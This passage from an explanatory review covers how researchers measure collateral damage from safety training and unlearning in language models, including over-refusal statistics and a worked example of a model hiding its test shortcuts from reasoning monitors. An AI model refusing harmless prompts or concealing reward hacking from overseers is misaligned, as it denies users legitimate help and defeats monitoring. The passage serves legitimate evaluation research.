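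DirectRefusal reduced benchmark scores much less in Lee and colleagues' comparison runs than in the 2025 experiments. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 0.2 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 1.9, though Qwen3-8B also began refusing 37.6% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 0.4%. One likely reason for the smaller losses is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xie and colleagues also saw no average loss when they combined rephrased examples with a version of LoRA. So the size of the loss depends on how much of the model the training can change, as well as on the examples.

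Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, retrained all the weights and found that ThinkSafe's examples did then have a cost. Their own method, OPSA, uses no fixed examples. The model being trained writes a response, and a frozen copy of the original, which also sees a safety instruction, supplies a target probability for every possible token at each position. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Where the copies already agree there is little to correct, so most of the change falls on the first few tokens, where a model commits itself to helping or refusing. Averaged over five models, their figures are:

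| Version | Safety score | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA's loss of 0.4 points is an average over five tests. The models lost an average of 2.1 points on the three mathematics and science tests and gained an average of 2.1 on the two programming tests. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 11.6 points on MATH500. A developer who cares about mathematics needs a separate limit on the acceptable loss in mathematics scores.

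These results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training keeps their output probabilities close to the original ones. They suggest that refusal training can mostly avoid the tax, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. None of the three papers specifies an acceptable loss in advance, so "comparable reasoning" still means that two averages are close.

### Calibration and diversity

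A model can keep its accuracy while losing its sense of when it is likely to be wrong. A calibrated model that gives 70% probability to each of 100 answers gets about 70 of them right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|$$

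where *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in group *k*. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 45% of the time has an error of 0.45.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with their chat versions on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 3 points, but calibration error was 0.02 to 0.07 in the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 in the chat versions. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence went from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. The chat models' responses were also less varied. An accuracy margin would not have detected the worse calibration or the reduced variety. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of this damage comes from safety training.

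Much of the loss is recoverable without further training. Hu and colleagues mixed the weights of the two versions. In the simplest form,

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

with *λ* between 0 and 1. Their main results follow an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but straight-line mixing behaved similarly. For Llama 3.1 8B on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, *λ* = 0.9 cut the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy at 51.0%, against 50.7% for the chat model. For the two largest Gemma models, the best mixture beat the chat version on MMLU-Pro by more than 4 points. Mixing also restored some variety to the responses.

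Mixing in the old weights can undo the new behaviour that a safety intervention produced. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the mixture moved towards the base model, and they warn that any mixture needs its own safety tests. A developer can adjust *λ* to trade safety against side effects, but has to measure both again at the chosen value.

### Saturated and memorised tests

Many familiar benchmarks have become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report it. A saturated test can still reveal a severe loss of capability, but a moderate loss changes the score only slightly. If even a damaged model can answer nine tenths of the questions, losing correct answers on a fifth of the rest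 lowers its score by only 2 points.

Evaluators can shorten a benchmark by dropping the easy questions. Kübler and colleagues show that questions on which the original and modified models agree take time to run but don't help detect a drop. They cut MMLU-Pro nearly in half while keeping most of the questions whose answers changed. The margin of acceptable loss must grow in proportion, because a 1-point loss on the full test is a 2-point loss on the remaining half.

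Benchmark scores can mislead when a model has memorised the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. If a model's score stays stable after a safety intervention, this may only mean that its memory of the test is intact. If the score falls, the model may have lost that memory rather than the ability being tested. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With about 100 copies, scores jumped, but they fell to almost nothing when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

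They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. Models trained on more than ten copies of the test got worse at predicting its solutions, yet in 14 of 17 cases fine-tuning improved prediction on problems with new numbers. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the balance between learning and forgetting may differ in larger ones. A developer who sees a drop on an old public test can check whether the model has lost ability or only memorized answers by comparing the versions before and after the change on reworded or newly written questions.

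### Tuning on the test

Even a fresh, difficult test loses its value if the developer uses it to design the intervention. Suppose a developer tries ten steering strengths that are all equally harmful and keeps the one with the best score on a 1,000-question benchmark. If 5.5% of answers change, each measured loss has a standard error of 0.74 points. The best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors better than the true value, so the chosen strength would look 1.1 points less harmful than it is. The bias is smaller when the ten versions tend to change the same answers, but it always makes the intervention look less harmful.

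*The Cost of Language* (2026), which tests an intervention on models that handle both images and text, shows how much results can depend on the choice of intervention strength. The paper treats significance tests as only nominal when they are run after picking the best strength for each task. At one fixed strength, the combined result over six tasks was still significant for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but no individual task's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. In two related models, the same fixed strength lowered some scores by 10 to 20 points.

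The gains from mixing weights call for similar caution, since Hu and colleagues appear to pick the best *λ* from scores on the same benchmark they report. Their finding that *λ* = 0.5 works well across benchmarks is more useful to a developer, who could fix that value before testing. If some tuning is unavoidable, the developer can tune on half of the questions and apply the margin to the other half. This works only if the developer doesn't respond to a failure by trying new settings until one passes on the same second half.

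## Behavioural invariance suites

Suppose an intervention changes 5% of a model's answers on a benchmark from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Its accuracy stays the same, and on a benchmark the size of MMLU it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percentage point. Yet one answer in ten has switched between right and wrong, and the newly correct answers don't help a user who relied on the ones that are now wrong.

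A behavioural invariance suite limits changes to individual responses instead. It consists of a set of prompts, an equality rule that decides whether two responses count as the same, and a budget *ε* for the share of prompts on which they may differ. Write *E* = 1 if the rule counts the reference model's response to prompt *i* and the changed model's response as the same, and *E* = 0 otherwise. The difference rate over *n* prompts is

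$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[1 - E\big(y_i^{\text{ref}},\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

and the changed model passes if *D* ≤ *ε*. A developer might set *ε* at zero for prompts where any change would be serious, such as what to do after an overdose, and at a few percent for the rest. The rule can also count only changes for the worse. In the example above, *D* is 10% if gains and losses both count and 5% if only losses do.

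### From CheckList to flips

The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after every change to a program. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought such tests to language processing with a method called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book on models that combine text with images, describes CheckList's three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases. An invariance test alters an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as changing a name in a film review, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test alters an input in a way that should change the answer in a known way. In a user study, participants with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

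A suite for interventions compares two models' answers to the same input, unlike CheckList's invariance test, which compares one model's answers to two inputs. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared image classifiers this way in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They called it a negative flip when a new version misclassifies an image that the old one classified correctly. To reduce negative flips, they trained the new version to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right.

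*Accuracy is Not All You Need* counted flips in compressed language models, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantisation methods and seven tests, accuracy moved by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains and losses roughly cancelled, even though a changed wrong answer can land on another wrong option. The models were less certain of their wrong answers, so compression changed a larger share of those, and on four-option questions at least a third of the changed ones typically became right. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. Safety developers may want to include these changes, since some wrong answers, such as an incorrect dose, can be much more dangerous than others.

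Flips and KL divergence rose together in that study, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, but a KL budget probably can't replace a suite. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The flip rate was close to the average total variation distance between the two models' token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05, but its relation to KL was less stable. For small changes, the flip rate was roughly a factor times the square root of the KL, and that factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would flip. A developer can therefore convert KL into flips only after measuring both on the same model and the same kind of text. The flip rate also doesn't distinguish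 a change to a harmless synonym from a change that starts a refusal.

### Regressions between versions

Recent work on ordinary upgrades shows how many regressions a suite can find. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. If the old model is 60% accurate and the new one fails on 5% of all questions that the old one got right, the negative flip rate is 8.3%, not 5%. On HumanEval, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the programming problems used, and each update broke 10 to 17 of these, or at least 8%.

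Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and on code, measures of how much the probabilities had changed, including KL divergence, more often improved the prediction. No signal worked best for every task and update, so a developer can't safely limit the check to prompts where the divergence is large.

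The regression rate also depends on how the prompt is worded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to search queries. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with a plain prompt and in 11.5% with a rubric-based one. A suite should therefore use prompts in the form users send them. Model upgrades usually change a model more than a single safety intervention does, so these rates may be higher than those after refusal training.

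### The noise floor

A model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes give different responses to the same prompt. To measure how often, a developer runs the reference model on the suite twice, with the same settings but different random seeds, and applies the equality rule to the two sets of responses. The resulting difference rate is the noise floor. If a changed model differs from the reference model no more often than this, the suite provides no evidence of a side effect.

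That doesn't prove there is none. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain prompt with probability *q* and the changed model with probability *q*′. The chance that two responses differ is

$$\underbrace{2q(1-q)}_{\text{reference against itself}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{q(1-q') + q'(1-q)}_{\text{reference against changed}}$$

Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the changed model refuses it 30% of the time. Two responses from the reference model then differ 18% of the time, which is the floor, and a response from each model differs 34% of the time, so the comparison detects the change. If the reference model refuses half the time, both rates are 50% however often the changed model refuses. If refusals fall from 40% to zero, the difference rate is 40%, which is below the floor of 48%. For prompts that the reference model refuses only some of the time, the developer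 should collect several responses from each model and compare how often each refuses.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, removes most of the randomness. Some remains because computers store token scores at limited precision, so the top two tokens can tie exactly. An irrelevant detail of the software can then decide which one is chosen. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of steps. If they are spread evenly, about 69% of 100-token responses contain at least one.

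Greedy decoding also shows only one of the responses a user might receive. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions each of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, then used a method from clinical psychology to test whether each question's change in accuracy exceeded measurement error. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, while 21% and 28% of questions, respectively, changed by more than measurement error. The newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen at law. For the Llama models, comparing one greedy run of each version gave 329 changes, but 83 of these were within measurement error. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 changes found by repeated sampling.

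Some of those changes are probably still noise. Cacioli applied the same threshold to every question, and for the Qwen models a shift of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as a change. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of ten answers from it will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the 95th percentile for the number of questions that appeared to get worse was 299, more than the 254 observed for Qwen. Running the whole procedure on two batches from the reference model would estimate the noise more directly.

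### Equality rules

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts two responses as the same only if every character is identical. It suits outputs that another program will read, such as an option letter or a command. It is nearly useless for long answers, because the reference model almost never produces the same paragraph twice, so the noise floor approaches 100%.

A developer can instead reduce each response to a label and compare the labels. Sheng and Lu used the chosen option as the label for multiple-choice questions, the final number for mathematics, and whether the program passed its tests for code. Such rules take little compute and are repeatable, but errors in extracting the label look like changes in the model. Sheng and Lu had to exclude responses that reached the length limit, because the grader would have marked unfinished answers wrong.

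Labelling responses also loses any distinction the labels don't cover. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave biology prompts to 18 frontier models, and nine of them often partly complied with dual-use requests. A suite that labels responses only as "refused" or "complied" can't record partial compliance, so it could show no difference if an intervention turned full answers into partial ones.

For free text, another language model can judge whether two responses are equivalent. This rule is the most flexible but the hardest to trust. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges from different model families to label responses from 21 open-weight models. The judges largely agreed on which harmless prompts a model had refused but often disagreed on which responses were harmful. A judge therefore seems adequate for counting needless refusals, but if a rule concerns harmful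 content, people need to check a sample of the judge's labels. If the developer also uses the judge to measure the noise floor, the floor will include the judge's inconsistency but not its consistent biases.

### Over-refusal tests

For refusal training, the most relevant suite consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The label is whether the model refused. Al Hasan and Biswas report these results on OR-Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge:

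| Model | Toxic prompts with a harmful response | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen 2.5 did well on both, so a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to be safe on this test. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh prompts, found instead that models refusing more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since including a model like Airavata, which does badly on both measures, weakens any trade-off in the data. The prompts also differ. *SSP-Bench* found a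 weak negative correlation between its over-refusal results and those of XSTest, and Llama 3 8B refused only 4.22% of harmless prompts on XSTest.

Both studies compare different models, so neither can show how an intervention changed any one of them. To use these tests as a suite, a developer has to run the reference model and the changed model on the same prompts. If Llama 3 8B refused 11% of them both before and after the intervention, its overall refusal rate has not increased, but the developer still has to check whether it refused the same prompts each time.

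Refusal rates on harmless prompts vary by topic and by the group mentioned, which an overall average doesn't show. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts on hate and discrimination and 3.3% of those on illegal activities. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same test. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

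Some papers combine refusals of harmful and ordinary requests into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses 500 ordinary requests and a set of harmful ones, and computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of harmful requests refused). Suppose there are 300 harmful requests. A model that refuses 80% of them and 2% of the ordinary ones scores 0.87. A model that refuses 99% and 15% scores higher, at 0.88, despite refusing over seven times as many ordinary requests. A limit on side effects therefore has to apply to the harmless prompts alone.

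The test is needed even when training data is carefully prepared, because models trained on correctly labelled examples may still reject harmless queries, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A developer can also build the limit into the intervention. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline questions that can't be answered from an image, while constraining the negative flip rate. The method can only keep the model's answer or replace it with an abstention, so every negative flip is a needless abstention. It sets the threshold for abstaining by counting how many correct answers would be lost on held-out images.

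### Coverage and wanted change

A suite can detect a change only if some prompt brings it out and the equality rule counts it as a difference. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, describes the update as a combination of several changes, including new reward signals and better use of user feedback. Candidate versions were checked for safety, behaviour and helpfulness, but this did not prevent the release of the flattering version. To catch the flattery, a suite would have needed prompts that invite it, such as a request for an opinion on a bad business plan, and a rule that compares the verdicts instead of the tone.

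Prompts sampled from real use cover common behaviour in proportion to its frequency. The developer also needs to write prompts specifically for rare but serious cases. As with a benchmark, the developer should withhold some prompts from whoever designs the intervention.

A suite can also preserve faults. If the reference model gives an outdated drug dose and the changed model corrects it, a rule requiring the same answer counts the correction as a failure. The developer can avoid this by checking the reference model's responses first and protecting only the good ones, as the negative flip rate does. For a fault that the intervention is supposed to fix, it is better to follow CheckList's directional test, in which the developer states beforehand how the response should change. Someone needs to read any unexpected differences. At a difference rate of 3%, a suite of 2,000 prompts leaves 60 pairs,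 which one person can review in an afternoon.

Even a change in the wanted direction can be misleading if the rule is based on the wrong evidence. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, but detects the shortcuts only by reading the model's written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning them. Before training, it might take shortcuts on 30 of 100 tasks and mention them on 20. If it still takes shortcuts on 30 tasks after training but mentions them on only 5, the measured number falls from 20 to 5 although the real number is unchanged.

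A suite that searched the reasoning for admitted shortcuts would record a fall from 20 to 5, which looks like a large improvement. To catch hidden shortcuts, the rule needs separate labels for whether the model took a shortcut, judged from its actions, and whether it mentioned the shortcut. A change from an admitted shortcut to a hidden one then counts as a loss, because people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning can no longer see what it did.

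## How unlearning research measures what is kept

Unlearning is supposed to lower some test scores and leave the rest unchanged, so researchers test every method on both a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. The training loss usually has one term for each set.

### The two common retain terms

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, define the ideal result as the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model costs far too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to minimise a weighted sum:

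$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

With a fixed *λ* this is an ordinary penalty, whereas primal-dual unlearning adjusts *λ* during training.

The simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, reverses normal training and makes the forget set less probable. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the push never ends, and it can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. Write *r* for the changed model's probability of a forget text divided by the reference model's. Differentiating the NPO loss shows that it multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

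$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

where *β* is a positive constant. At the start *r* is 1, and so is the factor. With *β* = 1, the factor has dropped to 0.02 by the time the text is 100 times less probable.

For the retain loss, Ren and colleagues describe two usual choices. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which rewards the model for predicting that text well. The other is the KL divergence to the original model, added up over the tokens of each retain text:

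$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{retain}} \sum_i \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<i})\big)$$

Like perplexity, the ordinary loss can fall even when the model's probabilities have moved away from the original's. A model trained with it can therefore get better at the retain text, perhaps by memorising it. The KL term instead preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and requires running a copy of the original model.

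Neither term directly protects anything outside the retain set, so a great deal depends on which texts the developer puts there.

### Representation misdirection

Some methods apply the same two-part design to activations instead of probabilities. One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* uses CUT, the method that caused the virology losses described earlier, and another version replaces it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). CUT pushes activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, while RMU pushes them towards a random direction.

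Before training, the program draws a random vector *u* of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Write *h*(*t*) for the changed model's activations at a chosen layer on token *t*, *h*<sub>ref</sub>(*t*) for the original model's, and *n* for the number of tokens in a text. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{n} \sum_t \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{n} \sum_t \|h(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2\Big]$$

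where *c* sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become. Training minimises the forget loss plus *α* times the retain loss.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so that the target was (6, 8). A word in a virology paper that produces (1, 2) is at a squared distance of 61 from the target, so training pushes its activations strongly toward the target. A word in a Wikipedia article whose activations have drifted from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9) adds only 0.02 to the retain loss. The researchers' experiments suggested that later layers process unusually large activations poorly, so the model can no longer use the text it is given. RMU retrains only the chosen layer and the two before it.

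The biology forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of material from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The training data did not include the benchmark's questions. The researchers had collected texts on ordinary biology and computing for the retain set, but instead they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because similar text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. Using Wikitext made forgetting easier, but nothing in the loss then specifically protected subjects closely related to the hazardous ones.

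The table gives the 2024 results. MT-Bench is a test of conversation over several turns, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

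Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU fell by no more than 2 points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, and their results show why the researchers used two tests of general ability, MMLU and MT-Bench. SCRUB left MMLU at 51.2% but cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, so the model still answered about half of the MMLU questions correctly but could barely hold a conversation. SSD left MMLU lower, at 40.7%, but MT-Bench much higher, at 5.48.

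As with CUT, the losses on MMLU were mainly in neighbouring subjects, in this case virology and computer security. If all 57 subjects are weighted equally, a fall of 30 points in each of two subjects lowers the average by only 1.1 points. Zephyr lost about that much, so a drop of this size in the overall score is compatible with heavy damage in the subjects closest to the target.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP count as utility

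Unlearning papers use the word "utility" for the ability a model keeps, but the three best-known benchmarks measure it on different material.

TOFU, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the source of the invented authors in the earlier experiments. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions about 200 fictional writers, then make it forget some of them. Utility is measured on the remaining fictional writers, real writers, and general facts. For each group, TOFU measures the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and how much more probable the model makes correct answers than wrong ones. It combines the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, which one low number reduces more than it would an ordinary average. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45.

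MUSE, from Shi and colleagues (2024), tests how well a model can be made to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. It measures utility as the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions about the retain set. The retain set is other news articles for the news task and a fan encyclopedia about the same stories for the novels, so the test for the novels covers knowledge very close to what the model must forget.

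Researchers who use WMDP to test the removal of hazardous knowledge usually measure utility on MMLU, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Other benchmarks measure utility on different material, so a method can preserve it on one benchmark and lose it on another. Primal-dual unlearning, for example, preserved utility on TOFU's invented authors but lost it on MUSE's BBC articles.

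The benchmarks also differ in whether researchers can produce the ideal result, a model trained without the forget set. In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget set in a short round of fine-tuning, so researchers can fine-tune another copy without it and test what that copy knows. The knowledge that WMDP tests comes from the original training, which is too expensive to repeat for each experiment. A model that had never read the hazardous virology papers would probably also know less about harmless virology. Some loss of knowledge closely related to the forget set is therefore correct by the retraining standard, but researchers using WMDP can't tell how much.

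### Boundary questions

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, directly measured the loss of knowledge close to what was being removed. Their benchmark, WMDP++, released in August 2026, adds 100 boundary questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, which are harmless questions close in subject to the knowledge being removed. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the hazardous questions in each field into 25 categories, then write four safe, expert-level questions for each. The biology questions were meant to cover topics such as the structure and evolution of pathogens, without laboratory recipes.

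These are the results of RMU in biology, in percent:

| Model | Hazardous questions | MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B after RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |

Zephyr's MMLU score fell by about 1 point, but its boundary accuracy fell by 51 points, far too much to be sampling error even on 100 questions. Its score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions fell by only 3 points, so even a general test in the right subject missed most of the damage. In cybersecurity, its boundary accuracy fell from 96% to 46%.

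With Llama, the damage did show up on MMLU. The score fell by 20 points, and for the cybersecurity version it fell to 23%, slightly below guessing. Tuning may partly explain the difference between the models, because Diamant and colleagues used weights published by RMU's developers for Zephyr but searched for settings themselves for Llama. A drop on MMLU is therefore a good reason to reject an unlearned model, but a steady score is only weak evidence that the model has kept its capabilities.

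The same study tested four other methods, including NPO and a variant of it, SimNPO. ELM trains a model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the target subject. OrthoGrad removes from each forgetting step the part that would affect a small retain set. All the questions have four options, so the methods are easier to compare by how much of the original lead over guessing survives. For Zephyr in biology, the published accuracies give these shares:

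| Method | Hazardous questions | Boundary questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| RMU | 16% | 30% | 97% |
| OrthoGrad | 14% | 15% | 82% |
| ELM | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| NPO | 1% | 1% | 51% |

RMU was the best at separating hazardous questions from harmless expert ones, but not by much. The other methods removed almost as much harmless expert knowledge as hazardous knowledge. SimNPO's high boundary score mostly reflects how little it removed, rather than precision.

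The boundary questions have weaknesses. GPT-5.2 wrote them and was also one of three models that judged their accuracy and safety. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but nobody with the right training checked the biology set, because it would have taken too much of specialists' time. It is also odd that Llama 3 8B, which gets 60% on MMLU, originally gave correct answers to all the biology questions that were supposed to require a doctorate. Perhaps the correct options stand out, as they often do in questions written by language models. In that case, the drop after RMU would show that the model can no longer make sense of text on these subjects, which is still damage, but it would be weaker evidence of how many facts the model lost.

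### Damage near the forget set

Other studies from 2026 also found that unlearning does the most harm close to its target, and they measured how far the harm extends. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They compared perplexity before and after each unlearning run on the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics.

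Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised perplexity to an average of 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on distant topics. The averages followed the same order for Qwen2.5-7B and for all three methods tested, but the size of the increase varied greatly. Gradient ascent, which had no retain term, raised perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B's forget sets to nearly 13 times its original value, while NPO and a third method raised it by no more than 65% on either model.

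Since perplexity can rise without any loss of knowledge, Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on distant topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the gap between the same topic and distant topics is small, and the loss on distant topics is almost a third of the intended loss. Gradient ascent without a retain term is a crude method, so these results are closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

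They then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and another text collection, they computed a damage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on the other text})}{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles elsewhere, *ρ* is 0.5. A statistical model that used only features of the texts, such as how similar the two collections were in meaning and vocabulary, explained 82% of the variation in *ρ* for topics it had not been fitted on. On a further topic held back until the end, the best statistical model explained 71%. Both figures are for gradient ascent on Llama, and the statistical model has to be fitted to earlier unlearning runs with the same language model and method. A developer who unlearns often could use it to spot risky forget sets early, but would still have to test the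 language model after unlearning.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, provide a sharper contrast between near and general knowledge. They made Llama 3 8B Instruct forget facts about real people and things, then asked about closely related ones, or neighbours. The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and its accuracy on MMLU:

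| Method | Facts to forget | Neighbours | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.5 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 64.0 | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain term | 57.5 | 70.5 | 63.4 |
| NPO | 22.9 | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 26.2 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 27.4 | 70.1 | 63.3 |

NPO lowered the model's score on neighbours by 14.5 points and on MMLU by half a point. Adding either retain term recovered between 2 and 3 of the 14.5 points, but the model then forgot slightly less. Gradient ascent with the KL term did worse on neighbours than gradient ascent alone, but it also forgot more. The choice between the two retain terms therefore seems to matter less than the choice of forget loss, at least at the strengths tested.

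Xu and colleagues got further by changing which retain examples the model saw. They measured how close each one was to the forget set in the model's activations and found that the closest suffered most. They then ranked the examples by distance and drew each with a weight of

$$w = 1 + \beta \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{m}\Big)$$

where *m* is the number of examples that count as close, and *β* sets how strongly training favours them. With *m* = 200 and *β* = 4, the nearest example comes up about five times as often as a distant one, and the hundredth nearest three times as often.

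They added this to KARU, their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to discourage the words that convey a fact. The neighbour score rose from 57.2 to 63.6 with PPO and from 57.0 to 65.7 with GRPO. The models also answered fewer direct questions about the forgotten facts correctly than before. But the higher neighbour score was still 16 points below the original model's, while the MMLU score remained at 63%.

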